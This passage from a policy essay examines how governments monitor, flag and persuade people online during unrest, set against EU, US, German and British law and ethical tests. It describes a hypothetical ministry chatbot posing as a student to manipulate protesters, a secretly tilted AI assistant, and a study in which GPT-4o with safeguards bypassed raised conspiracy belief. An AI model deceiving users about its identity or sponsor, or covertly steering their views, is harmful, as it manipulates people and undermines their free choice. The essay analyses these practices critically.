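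The Act also regulates trusted flaggers, whose reports platforms must handle first. In Britain, platforms gave this status to the government's disinformation unit. In the EU, national regulators award and can revoke the status, which is open to organisations with relevant expertise, including public bodies. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports on their notices, and the status covers only illegal content. But national law decides much of what is illegal. In Germany, insulting a politician can be a crime, so a flagger there may be able to report abuse that would be lawful elsewhere.

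Authors can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. They can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. This suggests that platforms make many mistakes, but the total does not separate decisions prompted by officials from the rest.

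Appeals can also lead to removals, because people who report a post can challenge a decision to leave it up. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, one dispute body describes more than 1,000 such complaints from three organisations and says it overturned the platforms' decisions 68 per cent of the time. The organisations chose which posts to complain about, so the figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

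An informal request can still escape these rules. If a ministry emails a platform to suggest that a lawful post breaks the platform's terms, the platform may treat the email as a tip and review the post under those terms. It could then tell the author that it acted on its own initiative. The author would have a right of appeal but might argue about the wrong issue without knowing about the ministry's email. India's Sahyog portal leaves authors equally uninformed, though there the platform has received a formal notice.

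The Act does not regulate police who read public posts either. It forbids governments from making platforms monitor everything their users publish, but officials can monitor public posts with their own software. European data protection law limits what police can store about individuals, but it generally does not require a warrant to read public posts.

### The crisis mechanism

The Act's emergency power, Article 36, was added late in negotiations in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that the draft would enable far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression. Legislators then changed the draft. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* explains that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can no longer declare a crisis alone and that its measures have time limits, but that the definitions are still vague.

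A crisis means extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A riot in one city would probably not qualify, though riots across a large country might. The Commission can act only on a recommendation from a board of national regulators. It can then require the largest platforms to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat and to take proportionate measures against it, as set out in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*. The platforms choose the measures, which can last up to three months and may be extended for three more.

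The Commission has almost certainly never used this power, since it must publish any decision it takes under Article 36 and there is no public record of one. In November 2025 it was working with the same board on a separate protocol for incidents and crises, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

European officials have put pressure on platforms during riots without using the crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act. In July 2023, after a police officer shot dead a teenager near Paris and riots spread across France, Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the Act, said on French radio that platforms could be banned from operating in the EU if they did not immediately delete calls to revolt. The Act allows only temporary suspensions, ordered by a court as a last resort. Platforms may still have deleted more than the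 law required because of the warning. Unlike measures under the crisis mechanism, such a warning does not require a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services and has no expiry date.

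## Legal limits on persuasion by the state

A ministry that leaves its critics' posts up but fills their feeds with its own messages has not restricted anyone's speech, so most of the law on free expression does not apply. No democracy could ban official persuasion altogether, because governments have to speak in order to govern, whether to defend a tax or to tell people to leave a flooded town. Lawmakers who want to ban only manipulation have to define it, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. People harmed by manipulation are also harder to find than people whose posts were removed, because they may never suspect that a hidden campaign changed their opinions.

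### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's 2024 AI Act is the most direct attempt so far to outlaw manipulation by AI. It has applied to public authorities as well as companies since February 2025. The European Commission's original proposal covered only "subliminal techniques". The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

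The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) list four conditions that a practice must meet to fall under the ban on manipulative AI. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the regulation.

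Suppose the interior ministry of an EU country faces weekly marches against a pension reform. Nearly all the marchers are peaceful, but a few have smashed windows. The ministry sets up a social media chatbot that poses as Lena, a student who has given up marching. It messages people who have said they will attend the next march, finds out what worries each of them and uses those worries to persuade them to stay home.

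The ministry is using an AI system, and it would still be responsible if a contractor ran the chatbot on its behalf.

The technique probably qualifies too. The ban covers deceptive techniques, which present false or misleading information to influence people, and Lena's whole identity is false. It also covers purposefully manipulative techniques, which are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. The European Commission gives the example of highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. The third category is subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, like an image that flashes by too quickly to notice, and Lena uses none. The ban can also apply when people know that something is influencing them but cannot resist it. In this respect, the ban is closer to Noggle's view of manipulation than to the view that manipulation must be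 hidden.

A technique materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission bases its test on consumer law and considers how an average member of the targeted group would probably react, so nobody has to prove that a particular marcher changed plans. The Commission also treats an intention to distort behaviour as sufficient for this condition, and the ministry built Lena to keep people at home. The ministry would therefore have a weak defence if it cited the eight-week covert experiment, in which a discreet assistant barely moved opinion.

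A case against the ministry would probably fail on the last condition, significant harm. The main types of harm the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and missing a march is none of these. A lawyer for the marchers could reply that freedom of assembly is among the rights the ban is meant to uphold, that the number of people affected counts towards how serious a harm is, and that the Commission accepts that harm to society can add to harm to individuals. But the Commission wants the ban interpreted narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines. The ministry would be more likely to lose if Lena preyed on a distressed teenager's loneliness and the teenager then attempted suicide.

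Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act probably does not prohibit a chatbot that tricks thousands of people into staying away from a lawful protest. The European Commission's examples of significant harm include a chatbot that incites people to attack a minority. Legislators wrote the ban mainly to protect people from injury and loss, not to protect political argument from the state.

The chatbot would be safer still if it carried the ministry's name, gave accurate information and left people able to weigh it. It would then count as lawful persuasion, which the ban does not cover.

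National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined. A government could therefore be ordered to switch Lena off without being fined. Britain has left the EU, so the Act does not restrict what the British government does at home.

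### The national security exclusion

The ministry might argue that the marches threaten national security. The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment kept this exclusion.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. A private contractor gathering intelligence for a spy agency can be exempt. If a spy agency lends its chatbot to the police for crowd control, the Act applies because it covers policing and public security. A company that sells one system for both intelligence and policing must also comply with the Act.

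The Court of Justice defines national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. An armed plot to seize parliament would threaten national security in this sense, but a peaceful march against a pension reform or an ordinary crime such as breaking a few windows would not.

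Governments decide what their essential security interests are, but the court has ruled that they cannot exempt a measure from EU law merely by calling it a matter of national security. That limit helps only if someone can test a government's claim. A regulator that asked about Lena might hear that the system was outside the Act and that its details were secret. The regulator would then have to challenge its own government's security services in court.

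### The duty to disclose a chatbot

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that the July amendment delayed only some of Article 50. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the delay concerns the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August.

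The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the obligations cover bots on social media. Disclosure must come by the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, so a bot like Lena could no longer pose as a student. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI if someone asks. Providers need not disclose what is already obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt.

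Another exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The Commission's examples include an "AI-undercover agent", and the exception can also cover public authorities other than the police. Since rioting is a crime, a ministry might claim that Lena was preventing crime. However, the authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of such work and include safeguards for other people's rights. A law on infiltrating violent groups would not easily cover thousands of peaceful marchers.

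The greater weakness is that Article 50 requires the chatbot to reveal that it is a machine, but not who is behind it. The ministry could relaunch Lena as an AI adviser from an invented parents' association. It would then have disclosed only the less damaging fact, since a chatbot becomes less persuasive when people suspect it of political bias than when it is labelled as AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission also wants AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to disclose whom they act for. That would expose the ministry if regulators treated Lena as an agent, but the guidelines are not binding and Article 50 itself does not contain the requirement.

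Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The label is not required if a person has checked the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. An official who properly reviews a ministry's AI-written posts can therefore publish them unlabelled. Private messages like Lena's do not count as published text.

### Government speech in the United States

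Under the government speech doctrine, American courts let the government choose its own messages, because the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech restricts what officials do to other people's speech, not what the government says itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a Utah city to display a Ten Commandments monument in a park while refusing one from a small religious group, because the monuments a city chooses to display are its own speech. The government needs this freedom because otherwise an agency that paid for advertisements against smoking might also have to pay for advertisements in favour of it.

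The government speech doctrine doesn't require the government to identify itself. *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) concerned beef advertisements that the government controlled and cattle producers paid for through a compulsory fee. Many of the advertisements credited "America's Beef Producers". Some producers objected to funding a message they disagreed with. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, holding that the advertisements were government speech and that the producers' claim did not depend on whether viewers realised this. Justice David Souter argued in dissent that voters are supposed to hold the government to account for what it says, and cannot do so if it speaks under someone else's name.

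Souter had the better argument for covert campaigns. The usual defence of government speech is that voters who dislike the message can elect someone else, and concealment removes that check. But the majority decided a narrower question about compulsory fees and did not rule that secret official propaganda is acceptable.

Other parts of the Constitution still bar the government from promoting a religion and bar officials from using their own speech to coerce others, as in the NRA's case against New York's financial regulator. But neither rule would help someone who had merely received a misleading message.

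### The ban on covert propaganda

Congress has done more than the courts to limit persuasion by the state, through its control of federal spending. Most of its spending laws since 1951 have forbidden federal agencies to use their funds for "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets this as a ban on self-praise, purely partisan material and covert propaganda. Covert propaganda is material that people would ordinarily call propaganda and that misleads them about its origin.

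The first major finding concerned a State Department office that had tried to win over the public and Congress to Ronald Reagan's policy in Central America. GAO (1987) found that the office had used "deceptive covert propaganda" to influence the media. Two later cases involved the George W. Bush administration. GAO's *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) found that the department had hired a commentator to discuss its school reforms regularly without making sure audiences knew about the arrangement. GAO also found covert propaganda in finished news stories that the White House drug policy office had sent to television stations, because the stories did not tell viewers who had made them. GAO's *Video News Releases* notes that these stories saved stations the cost of making their own. An agency could therefore easily find a station willing to broadcast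 them.

Barack Obama's administration broke the same rule on social media. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a message supporting its own clean water policy and used a service called Thunderclap to post it simultaneously from the accounts of 980 supporters. The message reached about 1.8 million people and did not identify the agency as its author. GAO ruled in 2015 that this was covert propaganda, even though the supporters had volunteered and knew the agency had written the message.

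The executive branch has not always accepted GAO's interpretation. When GAO objected to unattributed video stories about a new Medicare law, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2004) concluded that the stories were legal because they were informational. It reasoned that hiding the source is illegal only if the content also argues for something. GAO considers it critical whether the audience knows the source. Congress took GAO's side in 2005 and required agencies to identify themselves in prepackaged news stories.

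The American rule against spending federal money on covert propaganda, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies it, suits this kind of AI persuasion better than the EU's ban on manipulative AI. A chatbot can discourage a protester without arguing for anything, by choosing which true facts to mention. If a federal agency ran a chatbot such as Lena, GAO would need to establish only that the agency had hidden its role in a propaganda campaign, not that anyone had changed their mind or come to harm.

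Enforcement is weaker. No federal agency monitors official publicity, and GAO usually investigates at the request of a member or committee of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*. An agency that breaks the ban also breaks the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending money that Congress has not provided, and must report the violation to the president and Congress. Any sum counts, however small, as the campaign group Protect Democracy (2026) notes. But GAO cannot punish anyone, its opinions do not bind the executive branch, and recipients of the propaganda generally cannot sue under the spending ban. The ban applies only to federal money, so it does not stop a county sheriff from paying for fake personas with local funds.

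### The Smith-Mundt Act

A separate law, the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, authorised the American government to broadcast and publish propaganda abroad, and Congress later barred it from distributing the same material at home. An amendment passed in 2012 lets the State Department and the agency that oversees Voice of America make their foreign programmes available to Americans who ask for them.

The amendment kept a ban on those two bodies using their programme funds to influence American public opinion, although critics often describe it as having legalised domestic propaganda. The ban is hard to enforce because a video posted online for viewers in Cairo is also available in Chicago. The Smith-Mundt limits do not apply to other departments. The Pentagon has its own statutory ban on unauthorised domestic propaganda, and the rest are subject to the general spending rule. Congress enforces the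 Smith-Mundt limits mainly through budgets, hearings and requests to auditors, since the Act gives the public no clear way to enforce them.

### Germany's ruling on government publicity

In 1977, Germany's Constitutional Court set a firmer limit on official persuasion. The opposition Christian Democrats had taken Helmut Schmidt's government to court over its conduct before the federal election of October 1976. The government had published advertisements and leaflets praising its record, and had not done enough to stop the governing parties from using government publications as campaign material.

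The court ruled that Schmidt's government had broken the constitution. The judges accepted that government publicity is necessary, because citizens cannot judge policies that have not been explained to them. But they reasoned that the state belongs to all its citizens, and that a government distorts voters' decision about whether to keep it when it spends public money on helping its own parties. As an election approaches, a government must show the utmost restraint and stop publishing reports of its achievements at public expense. The judges also listed signs that information has become campaigning, such as promotional content with few facts or a sudden increase in publicity shortly before a vote.

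These signs are useful because an outsider can check them without knowing what ministers intended. A court could apply the same reasoning to a publicly funded chatbot that began mentioning the government's successes unusually often in the month before an election.

The court has since applied the duty of neutrality outside election campaigns, in a case about a protest. In 2015 the right-wing AfD party planned a demonstration in Berlin under the slogan "Red card for Merkel". The education minister, Johanna Wanka, replied on her ministry's website that the AfD deserved the red card and accused its spokesmen of encouraging radicalisation. The court ruled in 2018 that she had violated the party's right to equal treatment. Ministers may answer criticism of their policies with facts, but may not use their office to discourage people from attending a party's demonstration.

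Both cases depended on the rights of political parties, which can bring such disputes directly to the Constitutional Court. The pension marchers could not do so if no party had organised their protest. A party would also have to know who was behind Lena, and it would normally have only six months after learning of the conduct to bring a case.

### Britain's propriety rules

Britain relies mostly on professional rules for civil servants. The Government Communication Service's guidance on propriety requires official communications to be relevant to the government's responsibilities, objective and explanatory rather than biased or polemical, not party political, and worth the public money they cost. A campaign that frightened people about a protest would be hard to defend as objective and explanatory. None of these rules explicitly covers hidden authorship, and the Home Office worked through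 front groups for years under similar rules.

Senior officials enforce the guidance inside their own departments. Civil servants, but not members of the public, can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission if they think an instruction breaches the Civil Service Code. Objections are therefore left to people whose careers depend on the department, an arrangement that worked badly for the Canadian soldiers who questioned their orders.

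Some official publicity in Britain is subject to outside checks. A 1986 law bars councils from publishing material that appears designed to affect support for a political party. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, can rule against misleading government adverts. In 2010 it objected to two government newspaper adverts that used nursery rhymes to warn about climate change, because they described future extreme weather with more certainty than the evidence supported. The ruling is a good example of how to restrain official persuasion without silencing it, because the government could keep warning people as long as it did not exaggerate.

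### Freedom of thought

The human right to freedom of thought seems well suited to this problem. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both protect it. Governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs if the restriction passes the proportionality test, but freedom of thought is absolute, so they may never interfere with thought itself, even in response to a riot.

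Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, examined the right to freedom of thought in a 2021 report to the General Assembly. He proposed that nobody should have to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them or have them impermissibly altered, and that governments should create conditions in which people can think freely. To distinguish impermissible alteration from ordinary influence, he suggested considering factors such as whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden and how unequal the two sides were in power, all of which would count against Lena.

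The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, addressed algorithmic persuasion in a 2019 declaration. The Council's Committee of Ministers warned that "fine grained, sub-conscious and personalised levels of algorithmic persuasion" could affect people's ability to form opinions and make independent decisions. It urged governments to consider protection beyond existing privacy law and to start a public debate on where persuasion becomes manipulation. The declaration is not binding, and the ministers were at least as concerned about technology companies as about states.

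The right to freedom of thought may offer little protection against state persuasion, because no international court is known to have ruled that a government violated it merely by persuading or manipulating people. The closest case involved coercion. South Korea had offered prisoners better treatment and a better chance of parole if they renounced communist beliefs. In 2003 the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, upheld a complaint from Yong-Joo Kang, a prisoner who had refused. His situation was very different from that of free people who receive messages from a chatbot at home.

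Because freedom of thought is an absolute right, judges may find it safer to define interference so narrowly that hardly anything qualifies. A judge who decided that hidden emotional influence violates the right could not then excuse a vaccination campaign that used it, even if the campaign saved lives. Proof would also be difficult, because few people could show that a hidden message had changed their mind.

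Courts have been more willing to limit state persuasion in schools. In *Kjeldsen v. Denmark* (1976), parents objected to compulsory sex education. They lost, but the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may not use lessons to indoctrinate children against their parents' convictions, and must teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner". Norwegian parents won a similar case in 2007, by nine votes to eight, over a compulsory religion course weighted towards Christianity. The judges relied mainly on the right to education, and pupils, unlike social media users, are a captive audience. Still, the cases are evidence that judges can tell teaching from indoctrination by examining what a state presented and what it left out, without having to measure the effect on anyone's thinking.

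## Criteria for telling legitimate from illegitimate uses

A government can abuse these tools without breaking the law. The EU's ban on manipulative AI would probably not cover a chatbot that tricks people into missing a peaceful march, and Britain's rules on official publicity do not explicitly forbid a ministry to speak through a front group. The ten tests used here therefore go beyond the law, drawing on human rights standards, political philosophy and the record of the programmes already described. Most of them follow from the ideas that a government should be able to defend its methods openly and that it may argue against opinions it has to tolerate.

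### The publicity principle

In *Nudge*, a book about steering people's choices without forbidding any, Thaler and Sunstein endorse the publicity principle, which they credit to the philosopher John Rawls. In its simplest form, it bans a government from choosing a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. One practical reason for the rule is that secrets come out and embarrass the people who kept them. The more important reason is that a government that could not defend a policy to its citizens fails to respect them and treats them as tools.

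In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls set a more abstract requirement, that a society's basic principles be ones everyone could know and accept, knowing that others accepted them too. Immanuel Kant had proposed a similar test in 1795. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant thought an action affecting other people's rights was wrong if its "maxim", the rule behind it, was incompatible with publicity. Because the test applies to the rule, it leaves room for some secrets. For example, police can say openly that they carry out surprise raids while keeping the dates secret so that suspects don't leave beforehand.

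A government should state its rule specifically enough for the people affected to recognise what it is doing to them. Otherwise, it can cheat by describing a programme in vague terms that are easy to defend publicly, such as "We use all suitable means to prevent terrorism", when it could not defend a more specific description of the same programme, such as "We pay groups to influence Muslims and hide the payments".

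Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, disagreed with the principle itself because he thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right. He also thought that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly quiet. An official who expects a covert campaign to save lives as long as nobody hears about it reasons the same way. But outsiders can't check the official's calculation, and the secret may not last. When the Home Office's hidden campaigns became public, the campaigns cast doubt on Muslim groups that may have believed everything they themselves had published.

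Passing the publicity test does not make a policy right. ICE openly advertised for contractors to count negative references to the agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant's version has a related weakness, because the stronger a despot is, the more rules he can announce without defeating his own purpose.

### Arguing with people the state must tolerate

Brettschneider, in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, argues that a government can answer people who reject democracy while leaving their lawful opinions alone, because its power to speak is separate from its power to coerce. Coercion means threatening punishment to stop an action, an expression or a belief. The state should not coerce people over their political opinions, however hateful, because citizens can only freely accept equality if they are also free to reject it. But the state protects those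 opinions because it regards its citizens as free and equal, and it is entitled to say so. It should therefore protect a Ku Klux Klan rally that threatens nobody in particular, and also condemn the Klan. Brettschneider calls this use of the state's speech "democratic persuasion".

According to Brettschneider, the state may not use methods that violate fundamental rights, and it should condemn only views that are openly hostile to equal citizenship or cannot plausibly be reconciled with it. Opponents of affirmative action, for example, have a plausible idea of equality, so the state should not condemn them. By the same reasoning, a ministry could publicly condemn the view that Muslims should lose the vote, but not the view that the country should admit fewer asylum seekers. The claim of "two-tier" policing is harder to classify. Brettschneider does not accept every demand for equal treatment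 at face value, and mentions white racists who say they want only equal treatment for white people. But someone who thinks the police arrest white protesters too readily is making a factual claim, which a government can answer with arrest figures.

Fox (2016) argues in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion* that these limits are too loose. Brettschneider rules out subliminal messages but allows emotion and rhetoric, and the state can speak much louder than anyone else. Fox argues that people who adopt a value because of a rhetorical trick have not chosen it for themselves and will give it up more easily when challenged. He would let the state use non-rational persuasion only to make people aware of considerations they might otherwise miss. A photograph of a burnt-out library could do that for someone who thought the riot was harmless fun.

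Democratic persuasion also has to be open. Brettschneider compares this openness to publishing the law, which people need to know to live under it. A state that speaks through a front group does not meet this criterion, because it has not openly explained its values to anyone.

### What a legitimate use needs

A government should have to identify a specific threat of violence or another crime before it monitors, refers or silences people, but not before it openly argues against a rumour. The strictest version of this test is in ARTICLE 19's *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996), adopted by a group of legal experts in 1995. The *Principles* would let a state punish speech as a threat to national security only if the speaker intends to incite imminent violence, the speech is likely to do so, and the connection between the speech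 and the violence is direct and immediate. They also state that criticising or insulting a government, its agencies or its officials is not such a threat. Monitoring needs a looser standard, because police have to look for an attack before it is imminent, but they should still be able to name a likely target, place or group.

Every use needs a public legal basis. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) are a non-binding guide to when states may limit the rights in the main UN treaty on civil liberties. They require the rules to be clear and accessible to everyone, and they require the state to justify any limit. Without published rules, officials decide for themselves how far their job extends. Attenborough (2024) made this complaint in *Secretive Covid-era ‘spy’ agency repurposed to monitor social media during riots*, objecting that Britain's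 online information team had "no statutory footing". A government that is only speaking can meet this test more easily, by publishing a budget and rules for its campaigns.

Every use also needs independent review, because a programme's own managers are badly placed to notice that it has drifted from its purpose. The Siracusa Principles require that agencies responsible for public order answer to parliament, the courts or another independent body, and that people can challenge any limit on their rights. The reviewer must be able to see the secret parts of the programme. An agency may sometimes have to refuse even to confirm that a document exists, but outsiders can accept this only if someone checks that the agency is not hiding something embarrassing.

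Equal treatment of political sides distinguishes maintaining public order from protecting those in power. The Johannesburg Principles forbid restrictions on expression that discriminate by political opinion. Officials do not have to flag equal numbers of posts from each side. If one movement is doing most of the rioting, most of the flagged posts may come from its supporters, but officials should flag the same words when the other side uses them. The state can promote its own policies in its communications, but it should not use public money to help a party.

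Official messages must also disclose their source. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues for a moral right not to be manipulated but warns that a broad legal right could be vague and cover too much. He would start by banning the most egregious practices. Hidden official authorship is a good candidate, because each of the main definitions of manipulation gives a reason to object to it. Disclosure can be as simple as ARTICLE 19's acknowledgement that the British Foreign Office funded the development of the Johannesburg Principles, with a note that the positions are not necessarily the government's. Likewise, when officials ask a platform to hide a post, its author should be able to find out about the request, even if only later.

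What the government says must be true, and the fact that it persuades people doesn't show that it is. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them. A version with its safeguards bypassed was as good at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. Governments will inevitably make honest mistakes, so this test should require prompt public corrections instead of perfection.

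People must also be free to refuse an official message or an offer of help. Sunstein defends nudges, such as reminders and warnings, partly because they steer people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Police looking for arsonists cannot let people opt out of monitoring, which is one reason monitoring should require a specific threat. Refusal must not require much sacrifice either. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* that ICE's advice for opting out of its monitoring is not to post, which means giving up lawful speech in exchange for privacy.

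Evidence that a tool works and a fixed end date count in a government's favour, but neither is always necessary. The Johannesburg Principles require a "demonstrable effect" from any restriction that a state justifies by national security. Applying that requirement strictly to every tool would rule out trials, since a new tool has no results yet. It makes more sense to let a limited trial begin without evidence but renew it only if there is evidence that the tool works. A programme justified by an emergency should have an end date from the start, while permanent work, such as looking for threats to kill officials, may not need one if someone reviews it regularly.

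### The reversal test

One test is whether the people who support a tool would accept their opponents using it, since a change of government may put it in their opponents' hands. A British Conservative government built the unit that logged critics of lockdown, and a month after Labour took office the same unit was writing to TikTok about the riots. In the United States, The Intercept reported that another ICE contractor, Giant Oak, looked for "derogatory" posts about the country to inform immigration decisions under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

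The test can be applied by imagining the same method used by a government with different politics. For example, a government led by Nigel Farage might face riots after police kill a Black teenager, and officials might email TikTok about "concerning narratives" that the police are racist and ask what the company has done about them. Anyone who saw nothing wrong with the emails of August 2024 but would object to this one was probably relying on the good intentions of the people sending the emails, and a change of government can remove those people.

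The test can be too lenient. Both main parties may like a tool that neither expects to suffer from, which may be why ICE's monitoring survived changes of president. Asylum seekers and small minorities will never control the government, so the test should include them too. It can also be too strict, since some people would not trust their opponents even with a police force. The test works best for finding design faults. If supporters of a monitoring team fear how a later government would use it, they should identify the feature that worries them, such as a list of names, and ask whether the team needs it.

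### Five cases

Three of the cases in the table are real: the British emails to TikTok, ICE's count of criticism and the Home Office's front groups. The other two are invented. In the first, a ministry runs a version of the debunking chatbot that Costello and colleagues tested after the attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. The screen shows the ministry's name and the chatbot's purpose. A law passed beforehand requires the ministry to publish the chatbot's instructions, allow an outside audit and shut the chatbot down after 30 days. In the second, a ministry secretly persuades a company to make its AI assistant favour the government's asylum policy.

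| Test | Labelled debunking chatbot | Private flagging in a riot | Log of criticism | State-funded front group | Secretly tilted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific threat | Not needed | A real riot, but the known posts did not call for violence | Real threats, but criticism is not one | Real, but not from most of the audience | None |
| Public legal basis | Yes | Published remit, no named statute | Partly | Unclear | No |
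| Independent review | Yes | Little | Little | Little | No |
| Equal treatment | Depends on which theories it targets | Unknown | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Disclosed source | Yes | No | The programme is public, but people are not told | No | No |
| True content | Mostly | Not a message | Not a message | Not known to be false, except about its author | Uncertain |
| Freedom to refuse | Yes | No | Only by not posting publicly | Weak | No |
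| Evidence (counts in favour) | For beliefs, not for violence | None known | None known | Little | Little effect in the nearest experiment |
| End date (counts in favour) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Reversal test | Probably passes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The tilted assistant is the easiest case to judge. It would be illegitimate even if everything it said were true, because users would think they were getting a neutral answer.

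The chatbot does best, but a ministry that wants to copy the experiments should worry that some of the chatbot's arguments were closer to pressure than to evidence. For instance, it told people that unfounded theories disrespect victims and their families. That may be true, but it does not make a theory false. Under Fox's limit, the chatbot could mention the families as something the person had overlooked, but not as a substitute for evidence.

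The conversations may also change beliefs beyond the rumour itself. A month after the Kirk experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot scored about 3.3 points lower out of 100 on a general measure of conspiracy belief, which included the idea that governments conceal their role in harming their own citizens. Governments have sometimes done that, so an official chatbot might make people less suspicious of officials in general. The result was only just statistically significant, but it is a reason to have the chatbot run by a body that ministers do not control.

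Costello and colleagues found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats in how well the chatbot conversations worked. A ministry could still be partisan in choosing which theories to debunk, so it should also debunk false rumours that help the government. The ministry would also be collecting a record of who suspects it of what, and the chatbot would become a monitoring programme unless the law kept those conversations from the police.

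Private flagging is harder to judge than its failures on the tests suggest, because the officials had a real threat in mind. According to Cook, one official warned of "significant risks" that the posts would cause protests at asylum hotels to turn violent. The officials could have met the tests by limiting their requests to posts that urged violence or helped a crowd find a target, naming the rule or danger in each case, keeping a record for an outside reviewer, and telling the people who wrote the posts within a few weeks. The passage about "two-tier" policing would still have failed, since a complaint about the police is not a threat.

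ICE's log resembles the counts of hostile coverage that most press offices keep, which nobody regards as repression. But a press office has no reason to look up a critic's address or relatives, whereas ICE asked the contractor that counts negative references to also identify people whose posts it considered threatening. The agency could separate the two jobs, so that its press staff see totals without names and its security staff see only threats. Instead, it seems to have gone ahead with a broader arrangement. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE has since hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million.

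The Home Office defended its front groups as a way to protect campaigners, but it could have published its grants without naming the campaigners. A ministry that funds a group openly should also let the group write its own material and criticise the ministry. The group is not independent if it would lose its grant for doing so.

### Does disclosure ruin the message?

Labelling a chatbot as AI did not meaningfully change how persuasive it was in an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). This weakens an objection officials may raise, that a disclosed message will not work. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The researchers presented the conversation to all of them as outreach from a campaign promoting that policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label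 and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent notice that they were talking to AI, the kind of label EU law now requires, though nearly everyone already knew it was AI.

A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

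Half the effect survived full disclosure, so officials can take some comfort. If a debunking chatbot lost half of its 7-point effect, it would still reduce belief by about 3.5 points, compared with about one point for a list of facts. An honest ministry might lose less of the effect because it would have no order to conceal anything, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of disclosing that order from the effect of the rest of the disclosure.

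Losing that half may also do little harm. The philosopher David Luban, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that a policy's defeat by publicity is evidence of injustice only if people's resistance is at least partly justified. You are justified in listening more critically to someone who has been told to change your mind.

But this reply falls short when the resistance is unjustified. A young man drawn to Islamic State may dismiss an accurate account of life under its rule because the Home Office paid for it, and he is the person the campaign most needs to reach. The experiment provides little evidence about people like him, because participants had to stay for at least two exchanges and a real audience could leave. Participants who saw the instructions also judged the campaign's methods more harshly and wanted stronger penalties for it. Disclosure therefore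 puts an honest government at a disadvantage to a dishonest one until someone exposes the deception. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit, since an operator could also lie about its purpose.

### Is there time for review in an emergency?

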